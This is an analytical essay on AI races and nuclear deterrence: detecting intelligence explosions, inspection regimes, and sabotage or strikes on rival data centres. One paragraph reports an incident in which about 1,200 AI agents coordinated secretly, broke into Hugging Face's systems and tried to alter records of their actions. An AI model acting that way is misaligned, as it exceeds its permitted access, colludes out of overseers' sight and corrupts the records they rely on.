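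The company accounts Pimpale cites suggest a smaller saving. At two American rocket firms, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and overheads make up about 50% to 70% of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. Further savings would have to come from cheaper parts and production. Pimpale gives some reason to expect them. A star tracker, which measures which way a satellite is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand. A tenfold saving seems possible on this evidence, but a hundredfold saving would probably need the robot factories as well.

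The other side could respond with weapons that change course in flight or avoid missile defences altogether, rather than with more of the same missiles. Russia is developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo. In October 2025 it also tested a nuclear-powered cruise missile over a claimed 14,000 kilometres, although Kristensen and Korda think that missile is probably several years from deployment. Fearon adds that even with a perfect missile shield, a weapon could be smuggled into the country. If the AI leader relied on interceptors, it would also have to put tens of thousands of them into orbit or on the ground in full view of its rivals, who could start on countermeasures long before the shield was ready.

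### Attacks on command and control

A state can also lose its ability to retaliate if its weapons survive but nobody can order their use. The state leading in AI would have to blind its enemy's warning systems or block its launch orders until it had destroyed the weapons themselves. Fearon stresses that damage to communications is temporary, so a cyberattack alone would not disarm anyone, though it might give the other attacks enough time to work. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes a physical version, in which swarms of autonomous weapons hit command centres, and perhaps the nuclear weapons too, before anyone can respond.

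A cyberattack could move faster than any other method, but its chances of success are the hardest for outsiders to judge. According to Lalwani, the American command system consists of more than 150 separate systems. Some nuclear command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground. States can keep their most important equipment off outside networks and run several communication systems with different software. Pimpale, who is otherwise pessimistic about deterrence, thinks outright hacking of warning systems is unlikely, but that AI could find flaws an attacker could use to confuse or delay them. The attacker would probably have to stay inside the networks for a long time beforehand, and a victim that discovered the intrusion might take it for the start of a nuclear attack.

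Some states have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister, which may instruct the submarines' commanders to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to trigger retaliation if its leaders were killed. Cutting the links between a government and its forces might therefore set off the retaliation it was meant to prevent.

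Fearon says he has no answer if AI could brainwash or blackmail the people who run these systems. He adds that nuclear weapons might not be among the five worst problems in such a world.

### How many warheads would get through

Suppose a state has $N$ warheads. The leader destroys a share $d$ of them before launch and intercepts a share $i$ of the rest. If each warhead's fate is independent of the others, the chance that at least one arrives is

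$$P = 1 - \bigl[1 - (1-d)(1-i)\bigr]^N$$

If a state has 300 warheads and the leader destroys 99% of them and intercepts 90% of the rest, each warhead has a 1 in 1,000 chance of arriving, and the chance that at least one arrives is about 26%. If the leader instead destroys 95% and intercepts 80% of the rest, that chance rises to about 95%. The table applies the same formula to forces of other sizes. Its figures of 60, 620 and 4,400 warheads are the estimated total stockpiles of North Korea, China and Russia, although no state could launch its whole stockpile at once.

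| Warheads | 95% destroyed, 80% intercepted | 99% destroyed, 90% intercepted | 99.9% destroyed, 97% intercepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 45% | 6% | 0.2% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 0.9% |
| 620 | over 99% | 46% | 2% |
| 4,400 | almost 100% | 99% | 12% |

To get the risk from 300 warheads below 1%, the leader would need to perform about as well as in the last column, on its first attempt, against an enemy trying to survive. Building more warheads helps the defender, but making each one harder to destroy can help more. In the middle column, a state with 300 warheads would have a better chance of retaliating if the leader's performance fell to the first column's level than if the state built another 320.

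The formula is misleading when one failure affects many warheads at once. In the case of 95% destroyed and 80% intercepted, suppose that a cyberattack also has an 80% chance of disabling every command link, so that no missile is launched. The chance that at least one warhead arrives then falls from 95% to about 19%, because retaliation is possible only 20% of the time. If each warhead instead had a separate 80% chance of never receiving the order, at least one would arrive about 45% of the time. The average number of arrivals is 0.6 in both cases, but with the shared failure they all come in the 20% of cases where the cyberattack fails, and in those cases the leader should expect about three.

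Shared failures can hurt the attacker too. With 99% of warheads destroyed and 90% of the rest intercepted, a 10% chance that an unfamiliar decoy defeats every interceptor would raise the risk from 26% to about 33%. Losing track of one submarine with 200 warheads would be much worse, because all of them would survive and about 20 would get through.

The leading country's planners would therefore need to know how likely it is that one of their basic assumptions is wrong. They could not find this out by testing, because they could test a radar or an interceptor separately but not the destruction of another country's entire arsenal. Fearon doubts that even a very capable AI could produce a reliable probability of success for an operation with thousands of uncertain steps. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI that claimed to know, with complete certainty, where all of China's nuclear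 weapons were.

How many arriving warheads a leader would tolerate is a political matter. Many academic strategists think that destroying 90% of an enemy's arsenal gains little, because the other 10% would still be devastating. American policy has long favoured damage limitation, on the grounds that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. If AI made it likely that losses would be very small, some governments might take damage limitation more seriously. In a forthcoming study described in *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), Coates holds that a decisive strategic advantage requires the leading state to bring the expected harm from retaliation below an unacceptable level. Coates finds that powerful AI in one state's hands is unlikely to achieve this, because too many demanding technical conditions would have to hold.

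### What a superintelligence might do that nobody has thought of

All of these estimates involve weapons and sensors that people can already describe. Fearon objects to going much further and assuming that AI can do anything the laws of physics allow, because then no policy would be worth discussing. He argues that an AI could not predict which way an attack will come if a general decides by a private coin toss, or forecast the outcome of a process that depends on countless facts it cannot observe. He also cites Edward Geist of RAND, who argues that combining all the sensor data needed for a splendid first strike may be computationally intractable however good the computer is. Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far.

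The political scientists Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh doubt that people can draw such limits. Rendall and colleagues quote their view that a superintelligence "would have the powers that humans have traditionally ascribed to gods and God", and compare human speculation about disarming a nuclear deterrent to gorillas wondering how people might defeat them. Rendall and colleagues also criticise Fearon for seeming to discount superintelligence because it is hard to conceive of. Viruses killed people before modern medicine, when they were also hard to conceive of. Hendrycks and colleagues allow for the same possibility by including "unknown unknowns" in their list of potential superweapons.

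Fearon is convincing about methods a defender knows about, since the defender can usually counter them easily. But it can't prepare a counter to a method it has never heard of, and choosing routes at random would not protect a submarine from a new kind of sensor that could detect it anywhere. The appeal to godlike powers gives no reason to think that a disarming attack is feasible, let alone soon, but it is a reason not to treat a low estimate of that probability as zero.

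The survival of nuclear arsenals probably depends most on whether defenders can adapt faster than the leader can turn AI progress into weapons. Winter-Levy points out that some changes would be much easier to notice than others. Other states would see a vast new missile shield or an ocean full of sensors years before it was complete. But if AI let the United States get far more out of the intelligence it already collects, other states might not know that their launchers had become easier to find.

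In the first months after a fast software takeoff, the main threats to second-strike capability would be better analysis of existing data and cyberattack. Neither seems enough to destroy Russia's ability to retaliate in a first strike, because Russia has thousands of warheads and several ways of delivering them. China would be at more risk if most of its warheads were still in storage, and North Korea at more risk still. Over several years, the leader in AI might add satellites, drones and interceptors, but its rivals could use the same years to disperse and expand their forces. A large nuclear power that watches for these changes would probably keep its deterrent well beyond the first year after a rival reached superintelligence, though nobody has good grounds for saying how much longer.

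### Fear of losing the deterrent

Governments may act on the belief that their deterrent is failing long before it fails. Karl Mueller of RAND argues in his chapter of the collection that stability depends on what leaders think AI can do, rather than what it can really do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly argue that the mere impression that an enemy has AI that tracks submarines and missiles could undermine deterrence. The retired Air Force general John Shanahan warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that reliable detection of submarines could erode a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate.

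A government that fears losing its nuclear deterrent to a rival's lead in AI can try to protect its forces, but several obvious steps would make an accidental war more likely. It could allow lower-ranking officers to launch if they lose contact with the capital. It could also keep more missiles ready to fire on warning of an attack, which leaves less time to discover that the warning was false. Pimpale expects states to start taking such measures before anyone has finished the satellites and interceptors that would justify them. States might also consider attacking the rival's AI industry while their own deterrent still works.

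Secrecy makes the fear harder to dispel. The leader can't easily prove that it is unable to find its rival's submarines, and the rival can't prove that its own networks are free of intruders. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could instead try to show that it would not use such an advantage to threaten other countries' survival. They acknowledge that such promises may not remain credible after a huge shift in power, because both the temptation to break them and the people in office can change.

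Russia's search for new ways to deliver nuclear weapons shows that a country can react to a rival's missile defences before they are effective. Fearon links the search to Russian worries about American missile defence and to the US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited such defences. The Russians began work on a torpedo that no interceptor could reach, although American defences could not have stopped a large Russian missile attack and still can't.

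## Whether governments would notice in time

An intelligence explosion could happen in existing data centres, on chips bought months earlier, whereas a missile shield takes years to build and any state with satellites can watch its construction. $T_{\text{notice}}$, the time officials need to recognise the danger, therefore depends on how much they can infer from buildings and purchases, and how much they can learn from the researchers.

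### What outsiders can see

Large data centres are hard to hide because they have to get rid of so much heat. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites reliably reveal sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts. That is enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of AI computing capacity. Such a site fits into a fairly small building, but it needs rows of cooling towers, which few buildings of that size have. In one test, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

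Electricity use is another clue, since data centres draw a high, steady load day and night. But cryptocurrency mines do too, and some use as much as 500 megawatts. A state could also keep a site off the public grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, which is within the output range of the reactors on some aircraft carriers.

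Chip sales also leave a trail. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but had located the buildings for only 15% of the total. They think about a million chips would remain unaccounted for after further work. They can't rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though a cluster at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests looking for such sites with infrared images and the records of firms that supply other data-centre parts. It also warns that developers are getting better at spreading training over many small sites.

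A government could use all this to find most of a rival's large data centres, but it would learn little about what the AI inside them was doing. A company could move half its chips from serving customers to running automated researchers without adding a building, and its electricity use might hardly change.

| Signal | What a foreign government can learn | Bearing on an intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|
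| Construction and power use | Where large sites are and roughly how big | Weak: shows that one is possible, not that it has begun |
| Chip shipments | How much compute a country or company has | Weak, for the same reason |
| Staff movements | That a project has grown or become secretive | Some, but there are many ordinary explanations |
| Published models | What a developer could do some months ago | Some, until the developer stops publishing |
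| Algorithmic advances | Little without spies or leaks | Strong |
| Share of research done by AI | Little without spies, leaks or company reports | Strong |

### What stays inside the company

The two strongest signals that an intelligence explosion is starting are the share of AI research that AI does and how fast algorithms are becoming more efficient. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, proposes tracking both. Most of this information exists only inside the AI companies, which use new systems themselves before anyone else does.

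Some companies publish part of the evidence governments would need to notice an emerging superintelligence. Anthropic reported that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. A foreign analyst would learn a lot from this figure, but Anthropic could stop publishing it at any time. Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting laws either cover internal research poorly or don't say which figures companies must report.

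Even a fairly small hidden cluster could matter. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level at research, a single leading developer's present compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. By that estimate, one-hundredth of that compute could run the equivalent of tens of thousands, more than the thousands of people such companies now employ for research. The AI researchers would still need chips for their experiments, so a hidden cluster would probably make slower progress than one would expect from their number.

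If the danger is a rogue AI, the company may not know what is happening either. In the Hugging Face incident, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately coordinated through an improvised message board, broke into Hugging Face's systems and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. A more capable system might succeed in altering its records, which would mislead both the company and any government that relied on them.

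### No obvious moment to act

Even with better information, officials would still have to decide how much automation is too much. Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy points out that a nuclear strike is a distinct event, whereas AI improves gradually. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (Delaney, 2025) describes how the United States could add chips and enlarge its training runs a little at a time, so that China never saw a jump large enough to justify an attack. Even the point at which AI starts to improve itself is fuzzy.

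The early part of an intelligence explosion might look ordinary. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of $r$, the return to research effort, of between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI. Progress accelerates when $r$ is above 1, which is in effect the condition $\lambda > \beta$ in the growth equation. If these estimates held and nothing else slowed progress, its pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. If the pace rose by the same percentage every month, it would be about 1.5 times its starting level after three months and 2.2 times after six. In the model, the acceleration is slower at first, so the early change would be even smaller. An intelligence agency that judged a rival by its occasional releases could easily mistake this for a few months of unusually good progress.

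Michael Mazarr of RAND thinks the lack of a threshold is partly reassuring. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps", at different times in different fields, so that no single moment gives one country the chance to dominate the rest. But small steps can come quickly, and a project working at ten times today's pace could build up a large lead without any one step looking dramatic.

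Delaney disputes the claim that deterrence needs a clear red line, arguing that a threat can work even if nobody knows exactly what would trigger it. Russia does not know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, yet it is more cautious than it would be if incursions always went unpunished. Delaney adds that a worried state could begin with cyberattacks and minor sabotage, which would show its rival where the limits were and leave time to negotiate.

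The comparison with aircraft is incomplete because dangerous steps in AI may be harder to detect. A NATO radar operator can see that a drone has crossed the border, so only the response is uncertain. With AI, China might not know that the United States had taken a dangerous step, and the United States might not know which of its steps had alarmed China. Uncertainty could still make American leaders more careful about projects they expected China to discover, but it would do less to discourage secret projects.

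Gradual escalation works better if the window is long. Three rounds of sabotage and talks, each lasting a month, would use up a quarter of a one-year window. The sabotage would also have to be recognisable as a warning. If engineers took it for a software fault, it might delay the project, but nobody would learn where the red line was.

### Ambiguity and espionage

Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the RAND collection, argues that the most dangerous time is the long, uncertain period before AGI arrives. States would then be guessing at one another's abilities and intentions, as the United States and the Soviet Union did between 1945 and 1962, when they faced crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Progress in AI is harder to track than missiles, which can be counted, because it is hidden in datasets, private code and company computers. Kreps concludes that faster development could be safer, provided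 that other states can follow it. She also hopes that AGI would help leaders foresee how a rival might interpret their moves.

Her remedy depends on governments being able to observe test results, the scale of training and similar signs. She says this visibility is missing, and states that are racing have strong reasons to hide these signs. She also assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. If it is much closer, less of the ambiguous period is left to shorten, and going faster would mainly give governments less time to notice a rival's progress. Miles Brundage writes in the same collection that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety.

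Others expect spies to clear up much of the ambiguity. Delaney thinks China will watch American AI closely and that American companies probably can't keep its spies out. Brundage likewise thinks the leading companies are far from ready to stop capable states from stealing their work. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a project to build superintelligence would probably be too large to keep secret. If an intelligence explosion took months or years, spies would have a reasonable chance of reporting it before it was over.

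But it is easier to learn what a rival has built than to predict what it will lead to. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more doubtful than their American counterparts that today's language models can scale to superintelligence, so Chinese leaders might dismiss an accurate report of an American breakthrough as unimportant. He still estimates a roughly 70% chance that China will come to expect near-total loss of power if the United States alone gets superintelligence. Spies would probably speed up the discovery of a project more than they would speed up agreement on how dangerous it is.

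Companies have good reasons to protect their models from thieves and terrorists, but better security also makes foreign governments less certain about what those companies are doing. Delaney suggests that people who favour MAIM might want American companies to stop short of the highest level of security so that rivals can still monitor them. That would also make it easier for those rivals to steal the models.

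### False alarms

A government that attacked because of a mistaken report could start a war over a threat that didn't exist. The 2003 invasion of Iraq rested partly on claims about weapons stockpiles that inspectors later failed to find. Governments could easily make similar mistakes about AI, because a company might exaggerate its progress to impress investors, or a model might do far better on tests than in real research.

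Secrecy is an especially ambiguous sign. Two researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) said they would consider it a key milestone if companies began keeping models to themselves for an advantage in research. But in June 2026, under pressure from the US government, OpenAI at first released GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). A foreign analyst who saw only that the model had been held back might have wrongly concluded that OpenAI was seeking a research advantage.

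False alarms are also likely to be common simply because real ones are rare. If $\pi$ is the chance beforehand that an explosion is under way, $h$ the share of real explosions a warning system catches and $f$ the share of harmless projects it wrongly flags, then

$$P(\text{real} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi h}{\pi h + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose $\pi$ is 5%. A sensitive system that catches 90% of explosions and flags 10% of harmless projects would be right in only about 32% of its alarms. A stricter system that flags 1% of harmless projects would be right in about 72% of its alarms, but it would miss half of all explosions.

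Repeated checks increase the risk of a false alarm. If each monthly review had an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, there would be about a 52% chance of at least one within three years. In practice, an agency would often repeat the same judgement from month to month, which would lower the total but also let a mistaken view persist. Mazarr fears that rivals under MAIM would watch each other with something close to paranoia. Leaders can guard against false alarms by asking for confirmation from several kinds of source, but this lengthens $T_{\text{notice}}$.

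### What governments can inspect in late 2026

In the United States, government access to unreleased AI models is officially voluntary. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told agencies to create a secret test of models' hacking abilities. Developers can give the government access to models above a certain level for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence.

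It is hard to tell how this works in practice. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration finished the detailed framework in August but had not released it by 10 September. In October, Conner still could not establish which models it covered (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026). Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary "in name only". The National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outside expert can catch its mistakes.

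The arrangement is poorly suited to detecting an intelligence explosion. Its test measures hacking rather than AI research, and the 30-day access period is tied to a planned release. Developers can request an assessment of a model still in development, but a company that used its best model only for its own research might never trigger the access period.

Britain's AI Security Institute tests American models before release, but its access depends on the US government's goodwill. In September, the White House wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British saw them, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined for the second time in a month to submit a model. By mid-October the administration had changed its mind, according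 to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Germany decided in June to set up its own institute, according to LawAI's *Germany Establishes an AI Security Institute* (2026).

The European Commission has stronger legal powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that parts of the EU's AI law seem to apply to models used only inside a company.

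China's government can veto AI products and control what those products can output to users, according to the James Madison Institute, an American think tank that opposes giving Washington similar powers. This veto does not necessarily let the government see unreleased research, although Chinese companies would find it hard to refuse if it asked to.

None of these arrangements would let the United States or China inspect the other's laboratories. To learn about a rival's project, each government still depends mainly on spies and on what the developers publish. A government can do much more to monitor companies on its own soil. Chan and colleagues recommend requiring companies to report how much of their AI research is automated. They also recommend perhaps placing independent inspectors inside the companies, and cite American nuclear regulation as a model. Such inspectors would be most useful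 against a rogue AI, because the government they reported to could also send in the police.

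## How a rival's AI project could be attacked

Spying on a rival's laboratory is also the first step towards attacking it, since an attacker has to learn which machines and people matter. Hendrycks and colleagues put espionage at the bottom of an "escalation ladder", a list of hostile acts in order of severity. The next steps are covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, and missile or drone strikes on data centres or their power plants. The top step is "broader hostilities", in which the attacker hits many data centres at once or threatens targets unrelated to AI. They give nuclear weapons no separate step, but they mention climbing existing escalation ladders, which end in nuclear war between nuclear powers.

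| Method | What it damages | Can the attacker deny it? | How the defender adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage | The leader's advantage, if spies copy the model | Usually | Gives fewer people access |
| Covert sabotage | A training run, or chips that fail early | Often, because it can look like an accident | Goes back to an earlier copy, vets staff |
| Open cyberattack | Software, cooling or power | Partly: the damage is obvious but its author may not be | Fixes the flaw, disconnects systems |
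| Conventional strike | Buildings, chips, power supply | Rarely | Moves the work, rebuilds, disperses |
| Nuclear strike | Everything nearby, including people | No | Relies on its own arsenal |

### Espionage and covert sabotage

Spies can copy a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training and needs to run. Theft narrows the leader's lead without slowing the leader down. A supporter of MAIM, replying to *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* by Wildeford and Delaney, argued that this makes theft a kind of sabotage, because other states have most to fear from a large gap. If the fear is that the AI will escape control, theft makes things worse, because a second government then has the same dangerous system.

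Covert sabotage is meant to slow the leader. Hendrycks and colleagues describe insiders tampering with training data and hackers quietly degrading a training run so that the finished model disappoints. They point out that training runs are already unpredictable, which would help hide sabotage. MIRI replies that developers track a model's performance closely throughout training, so they would probably notice the damage and could go back to the last good copy of the model.

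Suppose hackers corrupt a 100-day training run on day 40 and engineers notice on day 50. The developer loses ten days of computing, plus however long it takes to find the cause and make sure the hackers are out. To do more harm, the hackers would need to make changes too small for the engineers to notice but large enough to spoil the model. That is presumably possible, but the hackers would struggle to tell whether they had succeeded.

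MIRI describes two tabletop exercises about superintelligence in which the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and both projects slowed but continued. MIRI's author had yet to see a game in which any kind of attack, including missile strikes, stopped AI development. The author admits the sample is small, and a game's result depends heavily on what its designers assume about sabotage.

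Wildeford and Delaney also expect advanced AI to be able to imitate another country's coding style and methods, so a victim might blame the wrong state. An attacker might welcome that, but a third country could use the same trick to start a quarrel between two other countries.

### Why a cyberattack often works only once

A cyberattack depends on a weakness the defender doesn't know about, such as a software flaw or a stolen password. Using the weakness tends to reveal it. Engineers investigate the damage, find how the intruder got in, and check their other systems for the same weakness. A second attack then has to use a different weakness, and the defenders will be expecting another attack.

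The best-known example is Stuxnet, a malicious program that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. Security researchers discovered it in 2010 and analyzed its code, and Microsoft fixed the Windows flaws it had used. MIRI reports that even while Stuxnet was working, it probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached.

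MIRI expects an attack on AI chips to have similar trouble reaching all of its targets. A country's chips come from several manufacturers and belong to different companies, so no single program is likely to work on all of them. Once the first machines failed, engineers elsewhere could protect theirs by switching off the power until they understood the problem.

An attacker therefore has reason to save its best methods for when they matter most. But those methods may stop working before then, because a routine update can fix a flaw even if nobody knew it was being exploited. The leading AI developer also has the best model for finding flaws in its own systems, and can start using that model as soon as it suspects an attack.

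There are exceptions. Some organisations take months to install security fixes, and a well-prepared attacker may have several unknown flaws in reserve. Physical damage also outlasts the flaw that made it possible. If hackers ruin the cooling system or a large transformer, the chips stay out of use until the operator finds a replacement, even if the software has already been patched.

### Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

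Until 2026, discussion of strikes on data centres was almost entirely theoretical. On 1 March that year, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone exploded near a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which studies data-centre reliability, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

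Iran was responding to an American military operation, Epic Fury. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), Iranian state media said the Revolutionary Guards had chosen the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence work. The drones damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from the fire-suppression systems damaged more equipment.

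AWS divides each of its regions into availability zones, groups of data centres kept separate so that one can fail without affecting the rest. The strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that AWS immediately warned of a "prolonged" recovery. In mid-September the company announced that it could not recover data held only in one of the Emirati zones or only in Bahrain. The Bahrain damage extended over several zones and exceeded what AWS had designed its services to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026).

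By then, most customers had moved to other AWS regions, where they restarted from backups or from data they could still copy, as Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. AWS was still replacing the damaged equipment. A handful of drones had disabled part of a rich company's network for more than six months but had barely reduced the company's total capacity. Amazon plans to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure.

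### Yandex and Sberbank

Ukraine's attacks in October were more systematic, hitting three of the six main data centres of Yandex, Russia's largest internet company. Drones struck the one at Sasovo on 8 October, one in Kaluga on 9 October and one in the Vladimir region on 11 October. Sasovo and the Vladimir site shut down completely, and Kaluga lost several modules. Kyiv called the strikes a response to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centres, according to Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026).

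Yandex regularly practised for the loss of a data centre by shutting one down and moving its work to the other five. It did the same after the first strike, although traffic on its network fell to about 70% of normal, according to Antoniuk (2026), *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike*. The third strike used up the spare capacity, and the company's cloud service went into emergency mode. Yandex had not planned for drones when it designed its data centres, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis*. It had enough spare capacity for an accident, but an enemy can keep attacking until that capacity runs out.

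Russians could not order taxis, make payments or open their email. The failures also affected banks, an airport's website and a service that people with diabetes use to monitor their blood sugar. By 29 October Yandex had restored the main functions of all its services, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026). By 10 November it had recovered 97.16% of its cloud customers' data, but the other 2.84%, perhaps 100,000 terabytes, was permanently lost, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026). Customers who had used the company's backup tools lost nothing. Experts expected replacing the damaged equipment to take about six months.

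The strikes also hit Russian AI research. Yandex trains models on three supercomputers, all in data centres that Ukraine attacked. The first attack shut down the building at Sasovo, which housed two of them, according to Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company’s supercomputers* (2026). The supercomputers run on Nvidia A100 chips, which Russia can't easily replace because of export controls. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, the strikes will probably set Russian AI back further but have little effect on the global race, because Russia was already years behind.

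Later in October, Yandex moved all three supercomputers to a new location. It is unclear how many of their chips still worked, but a company is unlikely to move machines that are beyond use. An attacker who wrecks a data centre may therefore leave the owner with many usable chips, which are the hardest part of an AI project to replace.

On 14 October, drones hit a data centre that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was building in Balakovo. The attack on the city killed one person and damaged several homes. The Insider's *Ukrainian drones attack Russia's largest Sberbank data center* (2026) reported that Sberbank's services continued as normal because the site was not yet in use. The centre was due for completion in early 2027, with room for about 120,000 servers. Of the 2026 strikes, this one came closest to a preventive attack on an AI project, which would also target capacity that the rival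 could not yet use.

### Why frontier sites are different

All of these sites were within a few hundred kilometres of the attacker or of territory it controlled, whereas the largest American AI data centres are thousands of kilometres from China and Russia. Iran and Ukraine were also already at war, so hitting one more kind of target added relatively little to the danger they faced. Ukraine's strikes show that a nuclear arsenal does not automatically protect a country's data centres, but not that anyone could safely bomb a nuclear-armed country in peacetime.

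In the Gulf strikes, cloud customers permanently lost data that existed in only one place. An AI developer's most valuable data is its models' weights, which are small enough that any careful developer keeps copies in several other buildings. Most cloud customers could carry on in other regions that had room for them, but a training run that already uses most of a frontier developer's best chips might have nowhere to go. A strike could therefore stop it for longer than the Gulf strikes stopped most of Amazon's customers.

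Frontier AI sites are much larger than ordinary data centres. The Council on Foreign Relations gives about 9,000 square metres as the historical average for a data centre, whereas the planners of Stargate UAE, an AI campus in the Emirates, first imagined a site of about 26 square kilometres. A drone strike that could disable an ordinary data centre would disable only a small part of such a campus, unless it hit something the whole site depends on. Brookings notes that the loss of key cooling or electrical equipment can take large computing clusters offline.

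Governments and companies can give up the advantage of distance by building data centres near an adversary. In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements to build frontier AI data centres in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which have cheap land and energy but are close to Iran and its drones. Iran has explicitly threatened Stargate UAE, and the Emirates are reportedly reviewing the project.

### How concentrated the targets are

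Large AI data centres often need electricity on the scale of gigawatts. An estimated 130 megawatts can power 100,000 H100 chips, so a one-gigawatt site could run about 770,000 of them, or nearly 4% of the 20.2 million leading AI chips that Epoch AI counts worldwide. If all of those chips used as much power as an H100, about 26 such sites could run them. Newer chips have different power needs, so this is only a rough guide to how concentrated computing could be.

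In practice companies spread their chips over many more buildings, and even a well-informed attacker might not know where all of them were.

The number of sites an attacker would have to hit depends on its aim. To stop one large training run, it might need to disable only one campus or a few linked ones. To prevent a country from doing advanced AI research at all, it would probably have to disable dozens of sites and keep them from reopening. That campaign would look like a general war on the country's economy, since many of those sites also serve banks, hospitals and shops. An attacker might instead target the factories that make AI chips.

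### Who could reach them

The United States has the longest conventional reach. In June 2025 its stealth bombers flew from Missouri to Iran and back to bomb the underground enrichment plant at Fordow. It also has bases, aircraft carriers and submarines with cruise missiles in the western Pacific. But China's air defences are far stronger than Iran's were, and many American weapons could reach sites deep in the Chinese interior only if aircraft first carried them across defended territory.

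China built its very large force of conventional missiles mainly for targets in Asia and the western Pacific. To hit a data centre in Texas or Tennessee without nuclear weapons, it would have to bring submarines or aircraft much closer to the United States than they usually operate. Russia has more practice with long-range cruise missiles, which its bombers and ships have fired at Ukraine for years, but it would also have to get them within range of North America. Both countries could instead put conventional warheads on intercontinental missiles, but American officers tracking one could not be sure that it was not nuclear.

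This inequality matters for MAIM, which assumes that each side can threaten the other's AI projects. If the United States can bomb Chinese data centres and China can't easily bomb American ones, China has to rely more on spies, saboteurs and hackers. It could also threaten American forces or bases in Asia, or go straight to nuclear threats.

A distant AI project could still be attacked with weapons launched from nearby. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases, including one in Siberia, with small drones that it had smuggled into Russia in lorries. A country without long-range missiles might try something similar, but small drones carry little explosive, the police could discover the preparations, and defenders would be hard to surprise a second time.

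An attacker whose conventional weapons could not reach a target could use nuclear weapons instead. These would add little against a data centre above ground, which ordinary missiles could disable, but they might destroy a deep bunker that withstood other weapons. They would be useless against sites the attacker could not find, unless it was willing to destroy a whole region's power supply, which would kill a great many people and invite nuclear retaliation.

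### Air defence and burial

The most obvious defence is to shoot down the incoming weapons. Suppose an attacker fires 20 missiles at a campus and the defender stops each with a probability of 90%. The chance that at least one gets through is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 88\%$$

and on average two do. Two nuclear warheads would be a catastrophe, but two conventional ones might leave most of a large campus standing. Moderately good air defence is therefore worth more to a data centre than to a city under nuclear attack. But the attacker can send more weapons. If it sends 100 cheap drones, an average of ten get through the same defence, and the defender may have spent far more on interceptors than the attacker did on drones.

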